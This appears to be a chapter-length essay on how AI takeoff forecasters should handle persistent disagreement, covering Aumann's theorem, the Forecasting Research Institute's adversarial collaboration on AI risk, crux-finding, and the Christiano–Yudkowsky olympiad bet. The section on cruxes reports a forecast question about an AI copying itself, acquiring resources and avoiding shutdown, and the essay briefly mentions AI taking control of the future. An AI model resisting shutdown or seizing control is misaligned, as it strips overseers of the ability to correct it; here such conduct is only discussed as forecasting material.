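All these tests apply to both forecasters, and a forecaster should take them herself before her peer does or at the same time. If she fails, she has rejected an argument that he never made. She should then give up the confidence she gained by rejecting it, which in the example lowers her confidence from 0.9 to 0.79. His rejection of her argument still counts, and if he passed the tests, it lowers her confidence further, to 0.62. If she then studies his argument, understands it and still rejects it, she can return to 0.79.

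A lopsided result also bears on whether the two forecasters are peers. If he passed and she failed, she has a reason to think he is more likely to be right about takeoff, because he has weighed both sides and she has compared her own argument with a misunderstanding of his. This reason doesn't depend on which argument is better. It is weak if he simply spent more time reading her side's essays than she spent reading his side's, because she could catch up in a few weeks. Until she does, he still has the better claim to have considered the whole question.

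If both forecasters pass, neither can still attribute their disagreement to a misunderstanding. One may still suspect that the other can't see how strong her argument is, even though he can state it, defend it and apply it to new cases. But she has no more evidence for this than he has for the same suspicion about her, so she should treat him as she would any other peer who understands her argument and thinks it is wrong.

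## Exchanging arguments, and what it means when the disagreement persists

Under certain assumptions, two forecasters who understand each other's arguments and keep talking will provably end with the same credence. Takeoff forecasters have been talking since 2008 and still disagree, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. What each forecaster should do next depends on which assumption fails.

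### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, made three assumptions about two people:

- They have a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities before any private information arrives.
- Each of them updates on new information by the rules of probability.
- Their present credences are common knowledge. Both know both credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

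The theorem is that their credences must then be equal, even if they rest on quite different information.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that, by common knowledge, includes their actual one. Because the first person's credence is common knowledge, she would have the same credence, say 0.7, whatever she had privately learned within that set. The event's probability over the whole set is an average of her possible credences, so it is also 0.7. By the same reasoning, if the second person's credence were 0.4, the probability over the set would have to be 0.4. But they share a prior, so the event can have only one probability over the set, and their credences must be equal.

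Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's credence. In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4. Maya can tell only whether the situation is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Tom only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. Each assigns a credence to the situation being 1 or 4, and it is in fact 1. Maya's credence is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3. Maya knows Tom's credence because it would be the same in both situations she considers possible. Tom knows Maya's because hers would be 1/2 in any situation. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. Their credences are not common knowledge, because Tom thinks the situation might be 3, in which case Maya would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

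### Reaching agreement by announcing credences

People usually make their credences common knowledge by saying them aloud. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that if two people share a prior and each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information, they will reach agreement just by taking turns announcing their credences and updating on what they hear.

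Suppose there are nine equally likely situations. Maya can tell only whether the true situation is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Tom can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each knows how the other's situations are grouped. The event happens in situations 3 and 4. The true situation is 1, so the event has not happened, but neither of them knows that.

| Speaker | Credence announced | What the announcement rules out |
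|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 |
| Tom | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would now have said 0 |
| Maya | 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 |
| Tom | 1/3 | Nothing more, since they agree |

Tom learned something new when Maya said 1/3 a second time, even though a listener might have thought she was being stubborn. By then she would have said 1 if the situation had been 4, so Tom could rule out 4. He then moved all the way to her credence and had no reason to stop at the midpoint, because he was working out what she must have seen.

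Tom could do this only because he knew what kinds of information Maya might have. Aumann shows how much harder it is without that knowledge. Two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses it once and gets heads, so her credence in heads on the next toss is 2/3, while the other tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. If each knows that the other had exactly one toss, they both infer one head and one tail and move to 1/2. But someone who has seen three heads and a tail also has a credence of 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may give more weight to his or her own tosses, and they may need several rounds of announcements before they agree. Takeoff forecasters are in this position, because they can't tell from another forecaster's credence of 0.9 whether it is based on one striking argument or ten years of evidence.

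Two people may also agree while both are badly informed. Suppose each privately tosses a fair coin, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each has a credence of 1/2, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's credence, however often they repeat it. If they told each other what they had tossed, they would know the answer at once. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. If the prior were changed slightly at random, each possible piece of information would almost certainly produce a slightly different credence, so the first announcement would reveal all the speaker's information. In the nine-situation example, Maya's 1/3 would become, say, 0.331 in one case and 0.336 in the other. People who say "about a third" hide that difference, so they need to exchange their reasons as well as their numbers.

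The transcript of a two-hour debate in which nobody changed their credence cannot by itself prove that anyone was irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite sequence of announced credences could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of complete certainty. In one of their examples, the two agree on 1/4 for four announcements and then both jump to 3/4. In another, an expert keeps repeating 3/4 while a student answers 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. The proof constructs a special prior for each conversation, so it doesn't show that such conversations are likely.

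### What a lasting disagreement implies

Conversations about takeoff have gone on for much longer than two hours, and most of the participants no longer expect a sudden agreement. If two people have announced their credences, believe each other's announcements and still differ, there are three possible explanations:

- They have different priors.
- At least one of them is reasoning badly.
- At least one of them doubts that the other is rational or honest, and so doesn't treat the other's credence as evidence.

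Economists have long argued about whether different priors can be reasonable. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He didn't think this objection was conclusive, because someone can respect a colleague's intelligence and still suspect him of a systematic bias, such as disregarding unpleasant information.

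In 2006 Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the first takeoff debate, argued that people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. Suppose one of two twins goes to a university where everyone studies economic history, and starts with a credence of 0.1 in a fast takeoff. The other goes to one where everyone studies the evolution of intelligence, and starts with 0.6. If they agree that chance decided who went where, neither can say that her own prior is more likely to be accurate. To keep it, she has to believe that it had a special origin, in that it would have been different only if the facts about takeoff had made a different prior appropriate, and that her sister's did not.

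Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen drew a harsher conclusion in *Are Disagreements Honest?* They argued that most people start from the prior that they reason better than others, yet criticise others for favouring themselves in the same way. By their own standards, then, these people are not disagreeing honestly, though they may mainly be deceiving themselves. Times and Seasons' *Agreeing to Disagree* (2006) repeats the pair's advice to look for signs of self-deception and to trust our own judgement less when we disagree. A reader of Econlib (2015) objected that the argument shows only that most debaters have different priors. That is a fair objection to the word "dishonest", but Hanson's question about origins applies to those priors too.

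### What Hanson and Yudkowsky made of their own disagreement

In December 2008, near the end of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote a post called *The Mechanics of Disagreement* about why two people who try to be rational might keep disagreeing. In his example, you tell an ideal reasoner that you are 80% sure a fair coin landed heads, and the reasoner replies that its probability of heads is now 25%. Your odds of heads were 4 to 1 and the reasoner's are now 1 to 3, so it must have independent evidence that is twelve times as likely if the coin landed tails, and you should accept its 25%.

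You should adopt the reasoner's 25% only if it believed your report and had already counted your evidence. If it ignored your report, its 25% reflects only its own evidence, which is three times as likely if the coin landed tails. You should then multiply your odds of 4 by 1/3, which gives 4/3, or a probability of about 57%.

Yudkowsky listed three reasons people could give for not changing their minds in a disagreement. Your opponent's arguments might be clearly flawed, he might clearly have failed to take yours into account, or he might clearly trust himself too much. Yudkowsky stressed "clearly" because creationists use all three reasons to dismiss scientists, and he thought a failing that outside observers couldn't see was a poor basis for confidence. He expected real arguments to turn into guesses about the other person's psychology before they settled anything. Hanson replied that if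 you knew your opponent would disagree only when you clearly had one of these failings, you would take his persistence as a sign that you did, and would back down. So you can use the list to stand firm only if you think your opponent uses it badly, and he may think the same of you.

### Whether real people can meet the assumptions

The natural reply is that nobody is an ideal reasoner. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that honest credences may be as hard to make common knowledge as the data behind them. Geanakoplos describes how people notice the face value of a signal but miss what it implies. A shopper can add up the price of a basket of goods, but would need far longer to work out what weather around the world had produced those prices. An ideal reasoner would do both at once. Similarly,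 a listener should be able to infer from "my credence is still one third" which arguments failed to persuade the speaker, but most listeners notice only that he hasn't changed his mind.

In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their credences within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε². That is on the order of 100 bits to get within 0.1, or 10,000 to get within 0.01, and the number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. Aaronson also gave a procedure that people with limited computing power could follow to imitate ideal reasoners, but it requires far more computation than communication, because the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1.

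Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore had enough time in 2021 to exchange the necessary messages, but no human could have done all the calculations. This limit explains well why they didn't converge, but it wouldn't justify either of them in not updating at all, because each could still learn something from the other's credence even if he knew he couldn't learn everything from it.

### An experiment with people who disagreed about AI risk

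The best evidence of what happens when people work on such a disagreement comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Takeoff speed is only one of the factors that matter to that question.

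*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the institute's 2022 tournament without either side materially changing the other's views. Critics replied that the participants hadn't spent enough time on AI, or had never heard the case for concern from anyone who could make it well. The new study was partly a test of these explanations.

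The researchers chose 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the researchers expected them to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

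Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when the tone became combative.

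| Credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but not all of that change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying attention to AI risk after the recent release of GPT-4. The sceptics moved in both directions, so their median rose while their average fell. The median concerned participant's odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

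*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such collaborations and found more reported changes of belief. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group explained that their experiments had shown the conditions under which each side's theory held. The participants who disagreed about AI had no experiment to run, so they could only ask what future events would change their minds.

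### The cruxes they found

The participants and moderators came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. All but one of the questions will have an answer by 2030.

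One of the strongest was whether METR, the group that measures AI time horizons, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The sceptics' median credence in a catastrophe would be 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by roughly 5%, to about 21.5.

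The concerned participants would generally learn most from questions about whether people can make AI systems safe, and the sceptics from signs of lethal new technologies or of AI seeking power. The researchers found that theoretical arguments seldom moved sceptics, but a demonstration would. Each group would also learn a lot from whether people it trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic's credence would be 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030 and 0.02% if they didn't. Updating this way is sensible, because worried superforecasters would presumably have seen something alarming. But it doesn't help anyone decide what to investigate, since the superforecasters would be waiting for evidence too.

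Several popular subjects mattered very little. Whether American economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030 had no informational value for the median person in either group. Longer-term growth mattered more, but only to the concerned group, whose most informative question was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. They gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%. This question is close to that of takeoff, since Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth only a little faster than 15% a year. So the groups did disagree about whether AI would transform the economy, but settling that would have left most of their disagreement about catastrophe unresolved.

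### Why views barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the persistent disagreement. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. The researchers thought the study provided moderate evidence against this, because each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out one that the concerned group had included, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The omission may mean that they understood the other side less well than it seemed.

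The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, but no single question explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement. The researchers suggest this may be because seven decades would still be left after 2030, or because there are better questions that nobody thought of. People may also interpret the same question differently. For example, when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality.

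The researchers found more support for the idea that the groups differed about the long term. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one of a list of very bad outcomes from AI occurring in the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned participants at 40%.

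The result most relevant to takeoff is that the sceptics expected AI to be better than people at nearly all mental work this century, but not to be in charge until several hundred years later. The institute says it doesn't yet know what explains that interval. Some sceptics mentioned physical abilities and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, which are both reasons to expect a gradual takeoff. If these explain the interval, part of the apparent disagreement about catastrophe was about how quickly AI would gain power once it surpassed people at mental work.

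Finally, the groups seemed to have different outlooks that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans, when they arrived, drove many less intelligent species to extinction, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. In Aumann's terms, these look like different priors, so Hanson's question applies. Superforecasters earn their title on questions where expecting little change makes forecasts more accurate, and AI safety researchers choose their field partly because they find its arguments convincing. Neither group therefore has much reason to think that its own starting point is the one that suits AI.

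Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret the steps. One pointed out that people who predict a break with precedent have to rely on theory, while people who expect precedent to continue can cite it. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade a group with an excellent forecasting record is probably wrong too. A third asked whether the concerned participants trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. We can't tell from the study, because it covered only one subject.

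The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers picked because they disagreed, so we can't tell from it how often such discussions fail in general. People who hold strong enough views to qualify may also be the least likely to change them. The sceptics did more than twice as much work as their opponents, and they had extra reading from the other side. The researchers never asked for credences conditional on more than one event, so the 5% figure for one crux doesn't show how far the groups would converge if five or six surprising things happened together. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, which will show which group predicted the near future better.

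### How to find a crux

The participants' difficulty in finding large cruxes has a partly mathematical explanation, which two takeoff forecasters can use to look for better ones.

Suppose forecasters are estimating the chance of a fast takeoff by 2045, and C is the claim that AI research can advance quickly without experiments on the scale of the largest systems. Each forecaster writes down three probabilities: that C is true, that a fast takeoff happens by 2045 if C is true, and that one happens by then if C is false.

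| | Credence in C | Fast takeoff if C | Fast takeoff if not C | Overall credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Second forecaster | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029 |

Their forecasts are about 0.17 apart. If they learn that C is true, their forecasts will be 0.3 and 0.2, a gap of 0.10. If they learn that C is false, their forecasts will be 0.05 and 0.01, a gap of 0.04. Either answer brings them closer, so C is a good crux. The first forecaster, who thinks C is likely, should expect an average gap of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.076 after they learn the answer. The second should expect 0.046.

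Now suppose the second forecaster thinks C hardly matters, and gives a fast takeoff only 0.02 if C is true. His overall credence is then 0.011 and the gap is 0.19. If C turns out to be false, the gap still falls to 0.04. But if C is true, the first forecaster rises to 0.3 while the second rises only to 0.02, and the gap widens to 0.28. They should find out that they disagree about how much C matters before anyone spends a year investigating it. Otherwise the first forecaster would expect evidence for C to persuade the second, when it would barely change his forecast.

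The choice of scale matters when credences are very small. In this last case, the first forecaster's odds start at about 22 times the second's and would be 21 times the second's if they learned that C is true, so measured in odds they would be marginally closer. Rosenberg and colleagues scored their cruxes on a logarithmic scale because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Forecasters whose credences in a fast takeoff are one third and 0.9 can measure their disagreement in percentage points.

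Resolving a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely it is to be true. Suppose both gave the crux a credence of 0.5, and their forecasts would be 0.2 apart if it were true and 0.1 apart if it were false, with the same person higher each time. Their present gap would be the average, 0.15. Whenever they agree on how likely a crux is, learning the answer will on average leave them as far apart as before, or further. Forecasters should therefore look for cruxes among the questions where their credences differ most.

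Forecasters' current credences also limit how much they can expect to move. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of one day reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. This is one reason the sceptics in the study had such small cruxes, and it matters much less for takeoff, where many forecasters have moderate credences. It also explains why an alarming event can be a poor crux. The median sceptic's credence would have risen to 1.3% after two AI disasters with increasing numbers of deaths, but he gave that sequence only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

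To find candidate cruxes, the forecasters can start by classifying the premise that one of them rejects. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Only a factual premise directly provides a crux, since events can show whether C is true. If the forecasters agree about C but not about what it would lead to, their disagreement is causal, and they need to ask what each expects to happen between C and a fast takeoff, since one of those steps may be a better crux. If a good crux resolves only part of the disagreement, so that the forecasters are still 0.10 apart when C is true, they can likewise look for a second question that would divide them in that case.

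### Common ground in 2025

People who disagree can also write down what they agree about. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and said they expected its effects to spread over decades. Many readers treated the two as opposites. Later that year, members of both teams published a joint statement of what they agreed on.

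They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, roughly an AI that could do everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They expected AI to do extremely well on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at some mundane tasks. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody yet knew how to make advanced systems reliably do what people intend, and that such systems shouldn't control anything critical. They supported transparency, audits and more expertise in government, and they wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

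The statement did not settle when strong AGI would arrive, or whether automating AI research would sharply accelerate progress. If C in the example above stands for strong AGI arriving in the near future, the two teams had found that their credences were fairly close given C, and that most of their disagreement was about C itself. They had also learned that high benchmark scores would not favor either team's view, since both expected them.

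## Finding tests that separate the views, and deciding before the results are in

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled in 2021 to find a near-term result that would separate their views, just as benchmark scores couldn't separate the two teams in 2025. *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky* is the transcript of their later conversations, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined. In it, Christiano says that both men expected AI to look much like other technologies in the near future, and that each then assumed the endpoint that seemed natural to him. He asked Yudkowsky to predict some difference between AI and other technologies that would appear before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky did not give one.

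An observation can separate two views only if the people who hold them give it different probabilities. If both sides are 90% sure that AI companies' revenue will rise, rising revenue has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about takeoff.

### The bets that fell through

The two men spent much of their first conversation, recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), looking for something to bet on. They began with Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code. Christiano guessed that its annual revenue would start below $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He was willing to consider betting on anything other than Christiano's forecast.

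Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would exceed a given figure, but this didn't work either. Big jumps in value would surprise him, but he didn't think a product's failure would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. They would have had to bet on how jumpy revenue was, and neither knew how to measure that. Revenue could also mislead them, because programmers might adopt a much better tool slowly, which would hide a jump in the technology, and competition might keep revenue low however useful the tool became.

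They then looked for a test in AI investment. Christiano put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said that his model more or less ruled this out, but he wanted a prediction they could check sooner. Christiano could only predict that investment would grow rapidly. Yudkowsky could also explain that, because an AI product might escape regulation for long enough to make enormous profits, as he thought Bitcoin had, and attract more investors.

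Christiano did make one prediction with an early deadline. He expected the chipmaker Nvidia to do worse than other companies that would profit from AI, because competitors would erode its margins. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when the semiconductor shares he bought instead of Nvidia's rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no forecast about Nvidia, so the result could show only whether Christiano had beaten the market.

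Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a clear disagreement about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude recoveries from a pandemic, and Christiano agreed. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended before such a year occurred.

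Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, later described a similar bet and gave a 25% chance that automation would push growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close to leave time for four such years. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the payment would come just before the end and depend on fairly arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would have raised his probability but made Yudkowsky wait longer.

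Yudkowsky had suggested other events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought the $10 trillion would come only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. These suggestions failed as tests because Yudkowsky had misjudged what Christiano expected.

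### Who may claim credit afterwards

In their first conversation, Yudkowsky said that recent AI systems had caught people with views like Christiano's unprepared. Christiano objected that nobody can say this without having made a prediction. He was willing to accept that their real disagreement might have no consequences anyone could observe in advance, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't credit his own view with great predictions or blame the opposing view for bad ones.

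This rule follows from how likelihood ratios work. We can tell whether an event favours Yudkowsky only by comparing the probabilities that each man would have given it beforehand. If Yudkowsky never stated his, he can easily persuade himself afterwards that it would have been high.

"It could be anything" becomes a forecast once someone attaches probabilities to it. Suppose Christiano gives a probability of 0.7 to smooth growth in a product's revenue, and Yudkowsky, who expects less predictable results, gives it 0.4. Smooth growth then favours Christiano by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and any other result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2. If five unrelated products all grow smoothly, the combined factor is about 16 in Christiano's favour. Christiano made the same point about Codex when he said that someone with such an open view should be a little surprised each time the boring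 thing happens.

The rule limits only what people may claim about their records. Yudkowsky could be right about how AI development ends without making distinctive predictions about the next five years. An onlooker would then have to judge his view by his arguments.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 the two men finally found a near-term event on which their forecasts differed. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which school pupils try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, held on separate days.

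Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. Christiano first thought it was out of reach, but settled on 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was roughly the same at the time. Christiano published the terms in February 2022, summarising the forecasts as under 8% for himself and over 16% for Yudkowsky. The terms covered the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and required the AI to exist before the contest it attempted.

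Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The hardest problem would usually be problem 6, but problem 3 would be used instead if the topics suggested that 6 would be easier for a machine. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the outcome can't favour either man.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out how he would judge the result in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet:

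- The developers must have finished the software, and built the computers to run it, before 15 July 2025.
- The AI must solve enough problems completely to win gold, with no partial credit.
- It must take no more than 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- It may write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system that a computer can check, but it must submit only one solution to each problem.
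- The developers must not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

The two forecasts weren't about exactly the same event. Yudkowsky had at one point referred to AI having the ability by the end of 2025, which would have allowed a later attempt at the same problems. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools or internet access, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule.

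The Manifold market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so a claim of victory from Yudkowsky alone would have been enough. A reader of Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", so by that account Christiano conceded.

### How much the result was worth

The likelihood ratio for a gold medal is at least 0.16/0.08 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's forecast. An onlooker who thought each man equally likely to be the better forecaster (odds of 1) should move to odds of at least 2, or a probability of at least 0.67 for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been at most 0.84/0.92 = 0.91, and the onlooker would have moved only to 0.48 or a little less. The shift would have been small because both men expected failure, and Christiano thought it only slightly more likely than Yudkowsky did.

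Christiano agreed in advance to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a doubling of the odds, for a gold medal, and to claim an eighth of a bit for himself otherwise. One commenter thought a doubling was far too much, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell everyone to double Yudkowsky's weight. Each of them had thought about the question for a few hours, and the bet was imperfect evidence about whose picture of AI was right.

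Bets like this are also a slow way to find out which forecaster is right. Going from even odds to 95% confidence in one of them takes about 4.2 bits of evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he gains 1 bit from a bet on these terms 16% of the time and loses 0.13 bits the other 84%. That averages to a gain of 0.05 bits per bet, so he would need about 85 independent bets. If he said 75% and Christiano said 25%, the average gain would be 0.79 bits, and five or six bets would be enough. But Yudkowsky had warned during their exchange that it would be very hard to find an event within five years on which they differed that much.

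### What the medal says about takeoff speed

The calculation so far concerns who forecast the olympiad better. To learn about takeoff speed, we need to know how much more likely a gold medal was if takeoff will be fast than if it will be gradual, and we can't get this from the two men's forecasts. Yudkowsky's higher figure didn't depend on expecting a fast takeoff. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he believed that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Many of them would presumably expect a gradual takeoff.

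Christiano gave several reasons why the bet revealed little about their deeper disagreement. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a sudden success there wouldn't show that progress comes in jumps in crowded fields, and there was almost no earlier trend to break. Theorem proving also wasn't economically important enough to test his claim that people invest heavily in valuable technology. In addition, the two men were optimistic about similar methods.

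Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the 2025 problems were a poor test of new abilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and a more specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 at the previous year's olympiad. A contestant could win gold in 2025 without solving a hard problem. Only one earlier olympiad since 2000 had at least five of its six problems rated 25 or less. According to Epoch AI, the models had mainly become more reliable, since each submitted a single answer to each problem and left no logical gaps in the five it solved.

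This analysis weakens the case for a jump, because AI had approached gold through a series of improved systems. Yudkowsky still deserves credit, though, because the analysis compares the July models with systems from a few months earlier, while Christiano made his forecast in 2021. By Christiano's own account, public progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

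Christiano had nevertheless said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on steadily enlarging AI systems. He would raise it by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. An onlooker who gave gold a 20% chance if takeoff will be fast and 15% if it will be gradual would raise her probability of a fast takeoff much less. If she started at one third, her odds would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and her probability to 40%.

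### The evidence on AI research in late 2026

Christiano had already described a more relevant measurement in 2021. He predicted that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at making further AI progress. He meant the output of the whole field, after allowing for realistic bottlenecks. The pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper held everything up. Christiano replied that if this prevented the doubling, he would have been wrong.

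Anthropic's research does not appear to have reached this point. AI did 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the automated part took no time, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which fits this estimate. The estimate could be too low if AI also helps people with the other 74%, or too high if AI does a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

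The rise in the share slightly favours Christiano's view, because he predicted in 2021 that AI would gradually automate AI research before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if the dangerous system was a prototype whose predecessors had never been useful enough to automate much research. But he didn't say that automation was unlikely, so by Christiano's own rule the rise is only weak evidence. The next stage will be more informative. If the share keeps rising at its average rate since March of five percentage points a month, it will pass one half in January 2027. Research should then be going about twice as fast, if the simple model is right.

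Christiano could accept Chan and colleagues' argument that automated research might compress years of progress into months. He could also accept a high estimate of how much AI progress speeds up AI research. Neither separates his view from Yudkowsky's, because they disagree about how much the world will have changed before research accelerates that far.

Epoch AI also maintains a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Yudkowsky would probably doubt that such an index measures the right thing. When Christiano asked in 2021 whether one could measure the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky wondered what the graph's vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the amount of computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

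The table shows how an onlooker could interpret some possible results.

| Result | Which view it favours |
|---|---|
| AI research runs at two to ten times its old speed for a year or more | Gradual |
| World output grows by more than 10% in a year because of automation | Gradual |
| AI research goes from less than twice its old speed to more than ten times within weeks | Fast |
| One new idea advances the capabilities index by several years' normal progress | Fast |
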